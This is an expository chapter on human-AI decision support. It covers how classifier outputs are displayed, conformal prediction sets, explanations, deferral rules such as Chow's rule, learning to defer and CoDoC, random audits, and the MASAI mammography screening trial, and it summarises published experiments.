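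Even with these measures, judging single cases by their outcomes is unfair because it can blame people for bad luck. A doctor who follows an accurate 90% score will be wrong one time in ten, and some of those sensible decisions will count as over-reliance. Luck tends to even out over many cases, so an employer can compare the total harm from errors in people's final decisions with the harm that would have come from following the model every time, or from keeping their first answers. Unlike a count of correct decisions, this comparison allows for one kind of error being worse than the other.

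Asking people how much they trust the model is no substitute for observing what they do. In the experiments by Nizri and colleagues, the perceptual correction changed what people did but not how much trust they reported.

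## What to show the decision-maker, and when

Suppose a classifier estimates a patient's risk of cancer at 6%, and the clinic orders further tests when the risk is 5% or more. The software could show the doctor the word "test", the number 6%, the phrase "6 of 100 similar patients" or a band such as "moderate risk". It could also list the diagnoses that remain plausible, highlight part of a scan, or warn that the training data contained few patients like this one. One model can supply all of these displays, but they let the doctor do different things.

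### Labels, numbers, bands and warnings

A label such as "test", shown without a probability, is quick to read, which suits a person with seconds to act. But it looks the same whether the patient's risk is 6% or 90%. Suppose the doctor knows about a recent clear scan that the model lacks. If such scans are twice as common among healthy patients as among patients with cancer, the scan halves the odds of cancer. A 6% risk falls to about 3%, below the clinic's threshold, while a 90% risk falls only to about 82%. A doctor who sees only the label cannot tell whether the scan should change her decision.

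With a probability, the doctor can do that calculation and use a threshold that suits the patient. The probability misleads her if it is badly calibrated or if she mistakes it for a confidence score. Displaying it as "6.3%" also suggests more precision than most data can support.

A frequency such as "6 of 100 similar patients had cancer" gives the same information as a risk score of 6% but is harder to mistake for the model's confidence. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 German doctors to work out how likely a disease was after a positive test. The doctors were right in 10% of cases when given probabilities and in 46% when given counts of patients. A risk score is already the result of the calculation those doctors struggled with, so rewording it as a frequency probably helps less. The word "similar" can also mislead,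 because it usually refers to patients with a similar score, while the doctor may imagine patients of the same age with the same symptoms.

Coarse risk bands work best when each has its own action, such as "no test", "test this month" and "test today". Staff can then treat similar patients alike without interpreting a number. But if "moderate" runs from 5% to 20%, two patients in the band can differ fourfold in risk, while patients at 4.9% and 5.1% fall into different bands. A band from 2% to 10% is also little help to a doctor whose threshold for testing is 5%.

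A warning such as "this patient is younger than anyone in the training data" gives the doctor a reason to rely more on her own examination or to call a specialist. It does not show whether the score is too high, too low or right, and she may have seen no more patients of this kind than the training data contains. The absence of a warning can also mislead, because a check on age and scanner type will miss a patient who is unusual in some other way.

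### How conformal prediction builds a set

A prediction set is a list of possible labels that contains the true label at a stated rate. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, can build such sets from almost any classifier. The common version needs a calibration sample of labelled cases that the developer did not use for training.

Suppose every patient with sudden breathing failure has exactly one of three causes: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A hospital wants lists of possible causes that include the true one for at least 80% of patients, and it has nine calibration patients.

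1. For each calibration patient, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true cause from 1. The result is high when the classifier thought the true cause unlikely.
2. Sort the nine results. Suppose they are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
3. Add one to the number of patients, multiply by the target rate and round up if necessary. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth result, 0.70.
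4. For a new patient, list every cause for which 1 minus its probability is at most 0.70. This means every cause with a probability of at least 30%.

If the classifier gives a new patient 50% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 15% for COPD, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If it gives 85%, 10% and 5%, the set contains only pneumonia. A larger set therefore means the classifier is less certain.

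The method works because the new patient is, in effect, a tenth draw from the same population. If the ten patients could equally well have come in any order, the new patient's result is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight lowest, and in those cases the list includes the true cause. This holds even for a poor classifier, though its lists will be long. A target of 95% would require a tenth calibration result, but there are only nine, so the method would have to list every cause for every patient. Avoiding this requires at least 19 calibration patients.

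### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over future cases and over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. It does not give this patient's list an 80% chance of being right, even though applied papers occasionally call the method "personalized" (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*). Suppose a hospital sets a target of 95%, and its lists contain the truth for 98% of 900 typical patients and 68% of 100 unusual ones. It has met the target exactly, because the lists contain the truth for 882 + 68 = 950 of the 1,000 patients.

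The long-run rate also depends on which patients happen to be in the calibration sample. With nine patients, it could easily be 65% or 90% instead of 80%. The typical deviation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many patients.

An average guarantee is especially weak when one label is rare. In the German screening programme, software that listed only "no cancer" for every woman would be right for 99.4% of them, so it would meet a 95% guarantee while missing every cancer. The developer can calibrate separately on women with cancer, so that about 95% of their lists include "cancer", but this requires a good number of known cancer cases.

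The guarantee can fail if the population changes, as can a recalibration. Some versions of the method adjust the cut-off when recent lists omit the correct answer too often. This could help when errors are discovered within days, but less when a loan takes two years to default.

### From a set to a decision

A doctor can compare a calibrated probability with a threshold. She can't do this with a set of labels, because it doesn't show which label is more likely, and a label it leaves out may still need attention. In the hospital example, the list omits heart failure whenever its probability is below 30%. If the threshold for testing is 5%, a patient with a 25% chance of heart failure should be tested for it even though it isn't on the list.

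Hullman and colleagues work through several ways a person might use a prediction set. Suppose pneumonia causes half of all cases, heart failure a third and COPD a sixth, and a 95% set lists heart failure and COPD. A doctor who divides the chances evenly gives each 50%. Another, who keeps their usual two-to-one ratio but reserves 5% for the chance that the set is wrong, gives heart failure 63%, COPD 32% and pneumonia 5%. Either estimate could be far off, because the classifier may have had strong evidence for one of the two listed diseases.

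A cautious doctor could instead choose the action whose worst outcome across the listed diseases is least bad. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this is the best policy for someone who wants protection against bad outcomes and knows only the coverage rate. This policy seems sensible for a cheap blood test but much less so for a risky operation, where the doctor would want to know how unlikely the worst outcome was.

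They argue that researchers have concentrated on proving coverage for prediction sets and paid too little attention to the decisions the sets are meant to support. They suggest starting with what the person needs, such as short lists or few serious errors, and then getting as much coverage as those needs allow. They do not conclude that hospitals should avoid prediction sets, since people may not use probabilities well either.

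### Experiments with prediction sets

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming objects photographed from odd angles, identifying emotions in online comments, or classifying names in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and the rest saw conformal sets. The sets included the correct label about as often as the three-label lists did, but averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

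People were more accurate with the sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks, though not consistently faster. For emotions, they got 59% right with sets and 55% with three labels. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single label, which suggests that much of the value came from a clear suggestion when the model was confident. The model alone was more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks, including emotions, where it got 67% right. On objects that the model recognised badly, such as batteries and blankets, people tended to be less accurate with its sets than without help.

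Neither kind of list included the model's probabilities, so the experiment did not test whether a set is better than a probability. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 600 people, who each labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible categories. They had either no advice or one of three kinds: the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with scores, or a prediction set without scores. The researchers had distorted 12 of the 16 images, for example with blur or artificial frost, to make them unlike the training data.

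Averaged over all images, people were 63%, 64% and 66% accurate with the three kinds of advice, and 41% accurate without advice. The differences between kinds of advice were larger on some kinds of image. On easy distorted images, people were right about 90% of the time with one label and its score, and about 80% of the time with sets. On hard undistorted images, accuracy with sets was 74% when the sets were relatively small and 53% when they were larger. The table shows accuracy on the hard distorted images, grouped by the size of the set that the method produced.

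| Display | Images with sets averaging 30 labels | Images with sets averaging 91 labels |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 24% | 52% |
| Top label with score | 17% | 41% |
| Top ten labels with scores | 36% | 30% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 51% |

On these images the scores were unreliable, and a single wrong label seems to have led people away from answers they could have found themselves. The sets grew very long and so still contained the true label in most cases. This is an advantage, but it depends on the kind of change, because the theory does not guarantee that sets will grow enough on unfamiliar cases. The overall average also overstates how much the sets would help in routine work, where fewer than three-quarters of cases would normally be distorted.

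People may do even better if they must choose from the classifier's prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports about 194,000 answers from 2,751 people who sorted images into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also click "Other" and pick any label. The people without that option were more accurate at every coverage rate worth using. If a set contains the right label 95% of the time, choosing a label outside it can help in at most one case in 20, and people apparently did so in the wrong cases.

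However, a person who must choose from the set will be wrong whenever it omits the right answer. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) count it as harm when the system causes somebody to get a case wrong that they would have got right alone. They found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm, and developed a way to keep the harm below a chosen rate, though it relies on an unverifiable assumption. The participants in the larger experiment also had only the image to go on. A doctor who has examined the patient may have a much better reason to choose an answer outside the set, and under the EU's AI Act, people overseeing high-risk systems are meant to be able to disregard the output.

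### Whether explanations expose errors

An explanation should, in principle, let a person check the model's reasoning. For medical images, it is often a heat map of the areas that most affected the prediction. If the map shows that a prediction of pneumonia depends on the bones and not the lungs, the doctor should distrust the prediction.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were to be causes. They saw some predictions from a standard model and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any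 patient aged 80 or over (Malcom and Smith, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without any model, and the table shows how it changed.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, which could have alerted an attentive clinician to the bias. Yet the maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even 7.2 points would leave accuracy about four points below the baseline. One likely reason is that a heat map shows which part of an image affected the prediction but not which feature of that part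 mattered. An engineer who compared hundreds of these maps might have noticed the pattern more easily than a clinician who saw three biased predictions.

Other evidence on heat maps is similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first without help, then with a model's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons saw the map last, so even that small gain may have come from looking at the scans again.

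Highlighted text may be no better. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians used software that underlined possible signs of autism in children's records, linked each to a diagnostic criterion and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, clinicians who had finished their training were right 67% of the time, and trainees were never right. Judging by the published percentages, trainees saw a wrong suggestion only four times, so the 0% is weak evidence by itself. But clinicians were highly confident whether or not the software was right, which is worrying because they had the underlined sentences to check.

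Explanations can also fail to reassure people when the advice is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment that compared explained AI advice with a checklist that doctors already knew. The advice improved the 121 participants' predictions. But Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, note that requests for a confirmatory test in negative cases rose from a rate of 0.30 with the checklist to 0.45 or 0.51, depending on the explanation. Trust was slightly lower with both of those explanations. The researchers used only correct advice, so the participants requested the extra tests to check advice that was right, and the experiment cannot show whether explanations expose errors.

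Explanations can still be useful. A refused borrower, for example, may need one to contest the decision. But a hospital that relies on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model has little evidence that they do.

### Before or after the person's own judgement

Advice shown first can save effort, especially when there are many possible answers, but it can also shape how the person reads the evidence. In the image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, participants could choose their own order. About 39% of those given prediction sets reported looking at the predictions first, compared with 17% of those given a single label. In each group, 23% said they formed their own idea first. A short list can narrow the search only if the person sees it before searching, so requiring a judgement beforehand removes part of the list's value.

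The usual argument for requiring people to answer before they see the model's output is that it makes them think. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation right away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the obstacles mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought.

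Asking professionals to record a provisional answer before they see an AI's advice may make them more resistant to the advice without making them better at judging it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They also found the advice less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, but it is worthwhile only if it makes people reject more bad advice than good.

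Asking people for a judgement before they see the classifier's output adds the least work when they already make that judgement as part of the job. In the German screening programme, the alert appears only if the radiologist judges an exam clear that the classifier rated suspicious, so radiologists who have already found the problem do not have to deal with an alert. On a quick task, the added time can be considerable. If a radiologist spent five seconds recording a first impression of an exam that takes 16 seconds to read, the reading would take nearly a third longer.

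Software can also withhold advice when the model is unsure. Zhang and colleagues suggest this for some hard, unfamiliar cases, because on images whose sets averaged 91 labels, people without advice did as well as people shown sets and better than people shown either of the other displays. But on images whose sets averaged 30 labels, sets raised accuracy from 24% to 45%, so hiding every long set would have done harm. A hospital would have to find the right cut-off from its own outcomes. The people without advice in that experiment never had any, whereas someone used to getting help may search less carefully when it is missing. The screen should therefore state that the model has no reliable advice, since a doctor could easily take a blank space to mean that the model found nothing wrong.

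## Dividing cases between the model and people

A display that withholds weak advice still leaves every decision to the doctor. A router saves more of her time by deciding some cases without her, so someone has to choose which cases she still sees. The obvious choice is to send reviewers the cases in which the model is least confident. This works well if the reviewers are nearly always right, but it can waste their time if they find the same cases hard.

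### Chow's rule

Researchers use the term selective prediction when a classifier answers some cases and abstains from the rest. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose an error costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer is always right. If the model's confidence in its label is k, an automatic decision has an expected cost of (1 − k) × L. The model should abstain when that is more than the cost of a review:

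(1 − k) × L > c, or k < 1 − c/L

If an error costs €100 and a review costs €10, the model should decide at 90% confidence or more and defer everything else.

The table applies this to 10,000 invented cases and a model whose confidence is calibrated. The model is 99% confident in 5,000 of the cases, 95% in 2,000, 85% in 1,500 and 65% in 1,500.

| Confidence needed for an automatic decision | Share decided automatically | Errors | Error rate among automatic decisions | Cost of errors and reviews |
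|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 50 | 1.0% | €55,000 |
| 95% | 70% | 150 | 2.1% | €45,000 |
| 85% | 85% | 375 | 4.4% | €52,500 |
| None | 100% | 900 | 9.0% | €90,000 |

Each step down the table automates more cases, but the added cases are less certain, so the error rate rises. The total cost is lowest in the second row, the one given by Chow's rule.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, the rule gives two thresholds on the risk score. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected cost is p × C_FN for clearing, (1 − p) × C_FP for testing, and c for a review. A review therefore has the lowest expected cost when p is between c / C_FN and 1 − c / C_FP, and the hospital should review patients in that range. If a missed disease is 19 times as bad as a needless test, and a review costs a fifth as much as a needless test, the range runs from about 1% to 80%. A review lowers the expected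 cost most at a risk of 5%, the threshold for testing, where the model's confidence in "no disease" is 95%. A hospital that deferred only low-confidence cases, with risks near 50%, would never review patients at 5% risk.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two thresholds to work out what a given amount of human review can achieve. Muric and Minton measure performance by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 when both are perfect. They simulated 10,000 cases, most with very high or very low scores, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. When reviewers could see at most 20% of cases, the best pair gave an F1 of about 0.93, and further review brought smaller and smaller gains.

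They also applied the method to their company's record-matching software, where the F1 exceeded 0.985 with fewer than 3% of cases going to review. But they had no true labels for those records, so they calculated the F1 by assuming that the scores were calibrated, which overstates the F1 of an overconfident model. They also assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, so in their framework more review can never make the results worse.

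### When people find the same cases hard

When a model has low confidence, it may be wrong, but a person may be no more likely to be right, because some cases, such as blurred scans, are hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether there were animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, using 80 photographs that a classifier had deferred. When people did not see the classifier's answer, they were right 66% of the time on photographs it had classified correctly and 50.5% of the time on those it had got wrong, which is about as often as if they had guessed.

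Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a different approach, learning to defer, in 2018. According to Leitão and colleagues, they objected that deferral based on confidence ignores how well the person would do. Let m be the chance that the model is right about a case and h the chance that the person is. An automatic decision has an expected cost of (1 − m) × L, and deferral has an expected cost of (1 − h) × L + c. Deferral is cheaper when

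h − c/L > m

The model should defer to a person when the person's chance of being right, minus the cost of a review measured in errors, is higher than the model's chance of being right. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is always right (h = 1).

Deferring by confidence and learning to defer can send opposite cases to doctors. Suppose a hospital has blurred and sharp scans, and counts a doctor's review as 5% as bad as an error. On the blurred scans, the model is right 60% of the time and doctors 62%. On the sharp scans, the model is right 85% of the time and doctors 97%, because they can look at the patient's earlier scans. The model's confidence on each scan matches these rates. If the hospital defers every case with confidence below 80%, doctors get the blurred scans and the model decides the sharp ones. The learning-to-defer rule does the reverse, because with 5 points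 taken off for the review, doctors score 57 against the model's 60 on blurred scans and 92 against its 85 on sharp ones.

| Scans that doctors review | Errors | Cost of reviews, in errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Blurred only | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| Blurred and sharp | 41 | 10 | 51 |
| Sharp only | 43 | 5 | 48 |

Reviewing only the low-confidence scans is worse than reviewing none. Chow's rule would set the confidence threshold at 95% and send both kinds of scan to a person. That is better, but it still takes 100 reviews to avoid two errors on the blurred scans.

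### Training a model to defer

Nobody knows h and m exactly for a new case, so the model has to learn when to defer from past ones. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a way to do this with a single classifier that has an extra output, "defer", beside the ordinary labels. The outputs, written q, add up to 1. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the training loss for one case, which is

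−ln q(true label) − d × ln q(defer)

where d is 1 if the person got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training therefore always pushes up the output for the true label, and also pushes up "defer" whenever the person was right.

Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when the output for each label is proportional to the chance of that label, and the output for "defer" is proportional, by the same factor, to the person's chance of being right. Suppose 70% of payments of some kind are fraudulent, 30% are honest, and analysts judge 80% of them correctly. Dividing each number by their total, 180, gives the best outputs, which are 39% for fraud, 17% for honest and 44% for "defer". The classifier picks the largest output, so it defers. It does this whenever the person's chance of being right is higher than the chance of the most likely label. This version of the loss does not include the cost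 of a review.

A learned rule can still defer more cases than it needs to. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to such a rule. In tests on finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, the share of patients deferred fell from 69% to 36%, while F1 stayed at 0.96.

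The bigger obstacle is a lack of suitable training data. Leitão and colleagues, several of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, point out that learning to defer requires a person's decision on every training case. A fraud team might review only the 5% of payments that are hardest for the current model to classify. Estimating what analysts would have decided about the other 95% is risky because those payments differ from the ones they reviewed. The method also doesn't account for how many cases analysts have time to review.

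Training the classifier and the deferral rule together causes another problem. The classifier may not learn to handle the cases likely to be deferred, since its errors on them no longer count. Its scores are then no use to the analysts who receive those cases, and its decisions on them will be poor if the analysts are away. Leitão and colleagues suggest training an ordinary classifier first and fitting the deferral rule afterwards.

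### CoDoC, a router for an existing classifier

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) follows that order. Researchers at Google and DeepMind designed it for medical classifiers that a hospital cannot alter because of regulation or because the manufacturer owns the software. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and a journal published the final version of the paper in 2023.

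For a new patient, CoDoC uses only the classifier's score. To train it, a hospital needs past cases for which it has the score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy.

1. Estimate how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, separately for those the clinicians judged rightly and wrongly. Smoothing across neighbouring scores helps, because few past cases have any particular score.
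2. Choose a weight between 0 and 1 for the importance of sensitivity relative to specificity.
3. For each score, use the estimates and the weight to compare the classifier with the clinicians, and defer wherever the clinicians do better.

The smoothing made almost no difference with large training sets but helped when the training set had fewer than 1,000 cases. Because CoDoC uses only the score, it treats all patients with the same score alike. If a blurred scan and a sharp one both scored 0.6, it would handle them the same way, even if doctors were much better at reading the sharp one.

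The main test used the records of 25,856 British women, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each exam, with a third opinion where needed.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

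The classifier was worse than the radiologists on both measures, but the combination had significantly better specificity than either alone, while the radiologists did about a third of the reading. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than the radiologists, though the specificities in the table imply only about 20% fewer. In an American dataset with a different manufacturer's classifier, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The test set had only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered the sensitivity by about three percentage points.

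The tuberculosis results show that deferring cases to people does not improve every classifier. In Dhaka, 23,954 people had a chest X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and the researchers used half of them to train CoDoC and half to test it. Five commercial classifiers and a group of radiologists judged who needed the laboratory test. CoDoC raised the specificity of three classifiers by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but required one human reading for roughly every three or four people. It did not improve the two strongest classifiers. To find out whether a better rule existed, the researchers let CoDoC defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and fitted those ranges to the test cases themselves. This gave CoDoC an unfair advantage, yet the gain was still tiny. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for reviewers.

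Another study of lung disease found a smaller benefit. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a classifier that detects acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest X-rays. Doctors alone were 80.8% accurate, and the classifier alone was 84.7% accurate. When the classifier passed uncertain cases to doctors, accuracy was 86.9%, but the margins of error overlap, so the improvement over the classifier alone may be due to chance. When doctors read the X-rays first and consulted the classifier if unsure, accuracy was 82.4%, lower than with the classifier alone.

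All of CoDoC's results come from simulations on old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) itself called the medical settings hypothetical. The simulations use a radiologist's decision from years ago, on the assumption that a radiologist would decide the same way if CoDoC had referred the exam. But the original radiologist read that exam as one of many ordinary ones, and no software had declined to judge it first.

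### How routing changes the remaining work

People behave differently when they know a model has abstained. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. Some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. For others, the software hid the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The table covers the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or hidden.

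| | Accuracy | Patients who needed a treatment and did not get it | Patients who got a treatment they did not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, with the message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the model's predictions removed the needless treatments they had caused, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without a model. They may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The share of patients left untreated rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests experience might help. Clinicians always saw the cases without a model first, so tiredness could also have contributed to the increase.

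Telling people that the classifier had deferred worked better in the Serengeti experiment. People who learned that it had deferred a photograph, but not what it had predicted, were right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for people who learned neither. Bondi and colleagues think that people who knew about the deferral may have looked harder. Participants answered a single question about each photograph, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some diseases and a gap for others, and a gap beside a confident prediction is probably easier to misread.

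The cases that remain are also harder, and a larger share of them are positive. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and a router clears 6,000 exams, including 3 of the cancers. The radiologists then read 4,000 exams with 57 cancers, so the base rate rises from 0.6% to 1.4%. The risk scores stay calibrated, because selecting cases by score does not change how often cases with a given score turn out to be positive. But the radiologists need to adjust their sense of how rare cancer is, and until they do, they may dismiss too many doubtful exams.

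People's past accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of the Serengeti photographs correctly, and deferring 1% of the images would have cut the number needing human review from 109,000 a month to about 1,000. On the deferred photographs, people in the experiment were right only about 60% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the experiment used different people and the researchers had chosen photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. Still, a designer who used 96% as the value of h for those photographs would greatly overestimate what review could add.

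Reviewers also vary from hour to hour. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their own system tracks whether the reviewer's latest decisions were right and defers less when accuracy drops. It outperformed ordinary learning to defer in tests with simulated reviewers, but it needs feedback on whether each decision was right, which can take years in breast screening. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as a function of workload instead, while *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also allows for reviewers who are sometimes unavailable.

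Routing may also weaken people's skills. A radiologist who rarely sees a normal exam gets little practice at recognising one, much as the Air France pilots in Elish's example had little practice at flying by hand. The worry is reasonable, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test it.

### Random checks on automatic decisions

If people see only deferred cases, nobody checks the rest for errors. A model that has become confidently wrong about a new kind of fraud will not defer those payments. Sending people a random sample of automatically decided cases reveals such errors. It also gives reviewers some practice on easy cases and supplies human decisions on ordinary ones. Leitão and colleagues say teams lack these decisions when they want to retrain their deferral rule.

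The number of automatic decisions to check depends on the error rate the organisation wants to detect. If a share e of automatic decisions are wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. For this probability to reach 95%, n must be about 3/e.

| Error rate | Cases to check for a 95% chance of finding at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
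| 0.1% | 2,995 |

In the example of 10,000 cases at the start of this section, checking 5% of the 7,000 automatic decisions would add 350 cases to the 3,000 deferred ones and turn up seven or eight errors on average.

Finding one error does not show that the error rate is too high. To tell an acceptable rate of 1% from an unacceptable 2%, a bank might check 900 cases and investigate if it finds 15 or more errors. It would then investigate needlessly about 4% of the time if the rate was 1%, and would detect a rate of 2% about 80% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only half, the bank needs to check about twice as many cases.

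Simple random checks become impractical when errors are rare. Of the exams tagged normal in the German screening programme, only about 1 in 7,750 contained a cancer that radiologists found. A hospital that let the classifier clear such exams would have to check about 23,000 of them at random for a 95% chance of including at least one such cancer. It could do better by checking a larger share of the exams just below the threshold, say 10% of them and 1% of the rest. Each error found near the threshold then counts as 10 and each error elsewhere as 100, so the hospital can still estimate the overall error rate. It would also need to follow up the women whose exams it cleared, since some cancers become apparent only later.

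The checks work best if the reviewer does not know which cases are checks, because someone who knows that the model has already cleared an exam may look less carefully. The hospital can mix them into the ordinary queue, but then it cannot label the other cases as deferred. Without that label, the Serengeti participants would have been somewhat less accurate, while the clinicians treating respiratory failure might have left fewer patients untreated.

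## Clinicians and diagnostic scores

Clinicians need a risk over a named period, an action that goes with it, evidence from similar patients, and time to act. For example, "a 15% chance of sepsis in the next 12 hours; take blood cultures above 10%" is far more useful than "sepsis score: 7", provided that the estimate holds for patients like the one being treated and appears before the doctor has ordered the cultures. The mammography score with the strongest evidence is not a probability, but it does come with an action.

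### How many radiologists read a mammogram

In the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with a model's support. From April 2021 to December 2022, software randomly assigned the exams of 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, a classifier that scores exams from 1 to 10. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read each exam that scored 1 to 9, and two read each exam that scored 10. The classifier also marked suspicious spots on exams that scored 8 or higher, and radiologists were to display these marks only after reading the images themselves. The most suspicious 1% of exams carried an extra flag, and radiologists were to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

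The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with interval cancers calculated from the rates that Gommers and colleagues report.

| | With the classifier | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
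| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

With the classifier, radiologists recalled 83 more women, found 76 more cancers and did 44% fewer readings. The reduction in reading time would be smaller than 44% if radiologists took longer over exams that nobody else would check.

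Once enough outcomes are known, ranked scores can be converted into cancer rates. According to Springer Medicine, the trial's interim results showed about 72 cancers per 1,000 exams that scored 10 and 278 per 1,000 exams with the extra flag, compared with 6 per 1,000 across the whole AI group. A score of 10 was apparently rarer in this part of Sweden than the one in ten exams that the scale's definition suggests. Even if all 244 cancers found in the group by then were in exams that scored 10, a rate of 72 per 1,000 means there were at most about 3,400 such exams, or 8% of the total.

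These frequencies also depend on what the radiologists did. They saw the score, two of them read every exam scored 10, and they had an instruction about the top 1%, so a high score may have made them search harder. The control group cannot show how much harder, because the researchers never ran the classifier on its exams, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The radiologists also used their own judgment, recalling only 189 of the 490 women with the extra flag. Of those 189, 136 had cancer. The other 301 exams presumably looked like obvious false alarms, though only follow-up could confirm that they were.

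MASAI is therefore strong evidence for the procedure as a whole but weaker evidence about the score, because the trial introduced the second reader, the marks, the score in the worklist and the recall instruction together and cannot separate their effects. Radiologists at one unit did all the reading, and 14 of the 16 in the interim analysis had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A clinic with less experienced staff might not get the same results from a single reader.

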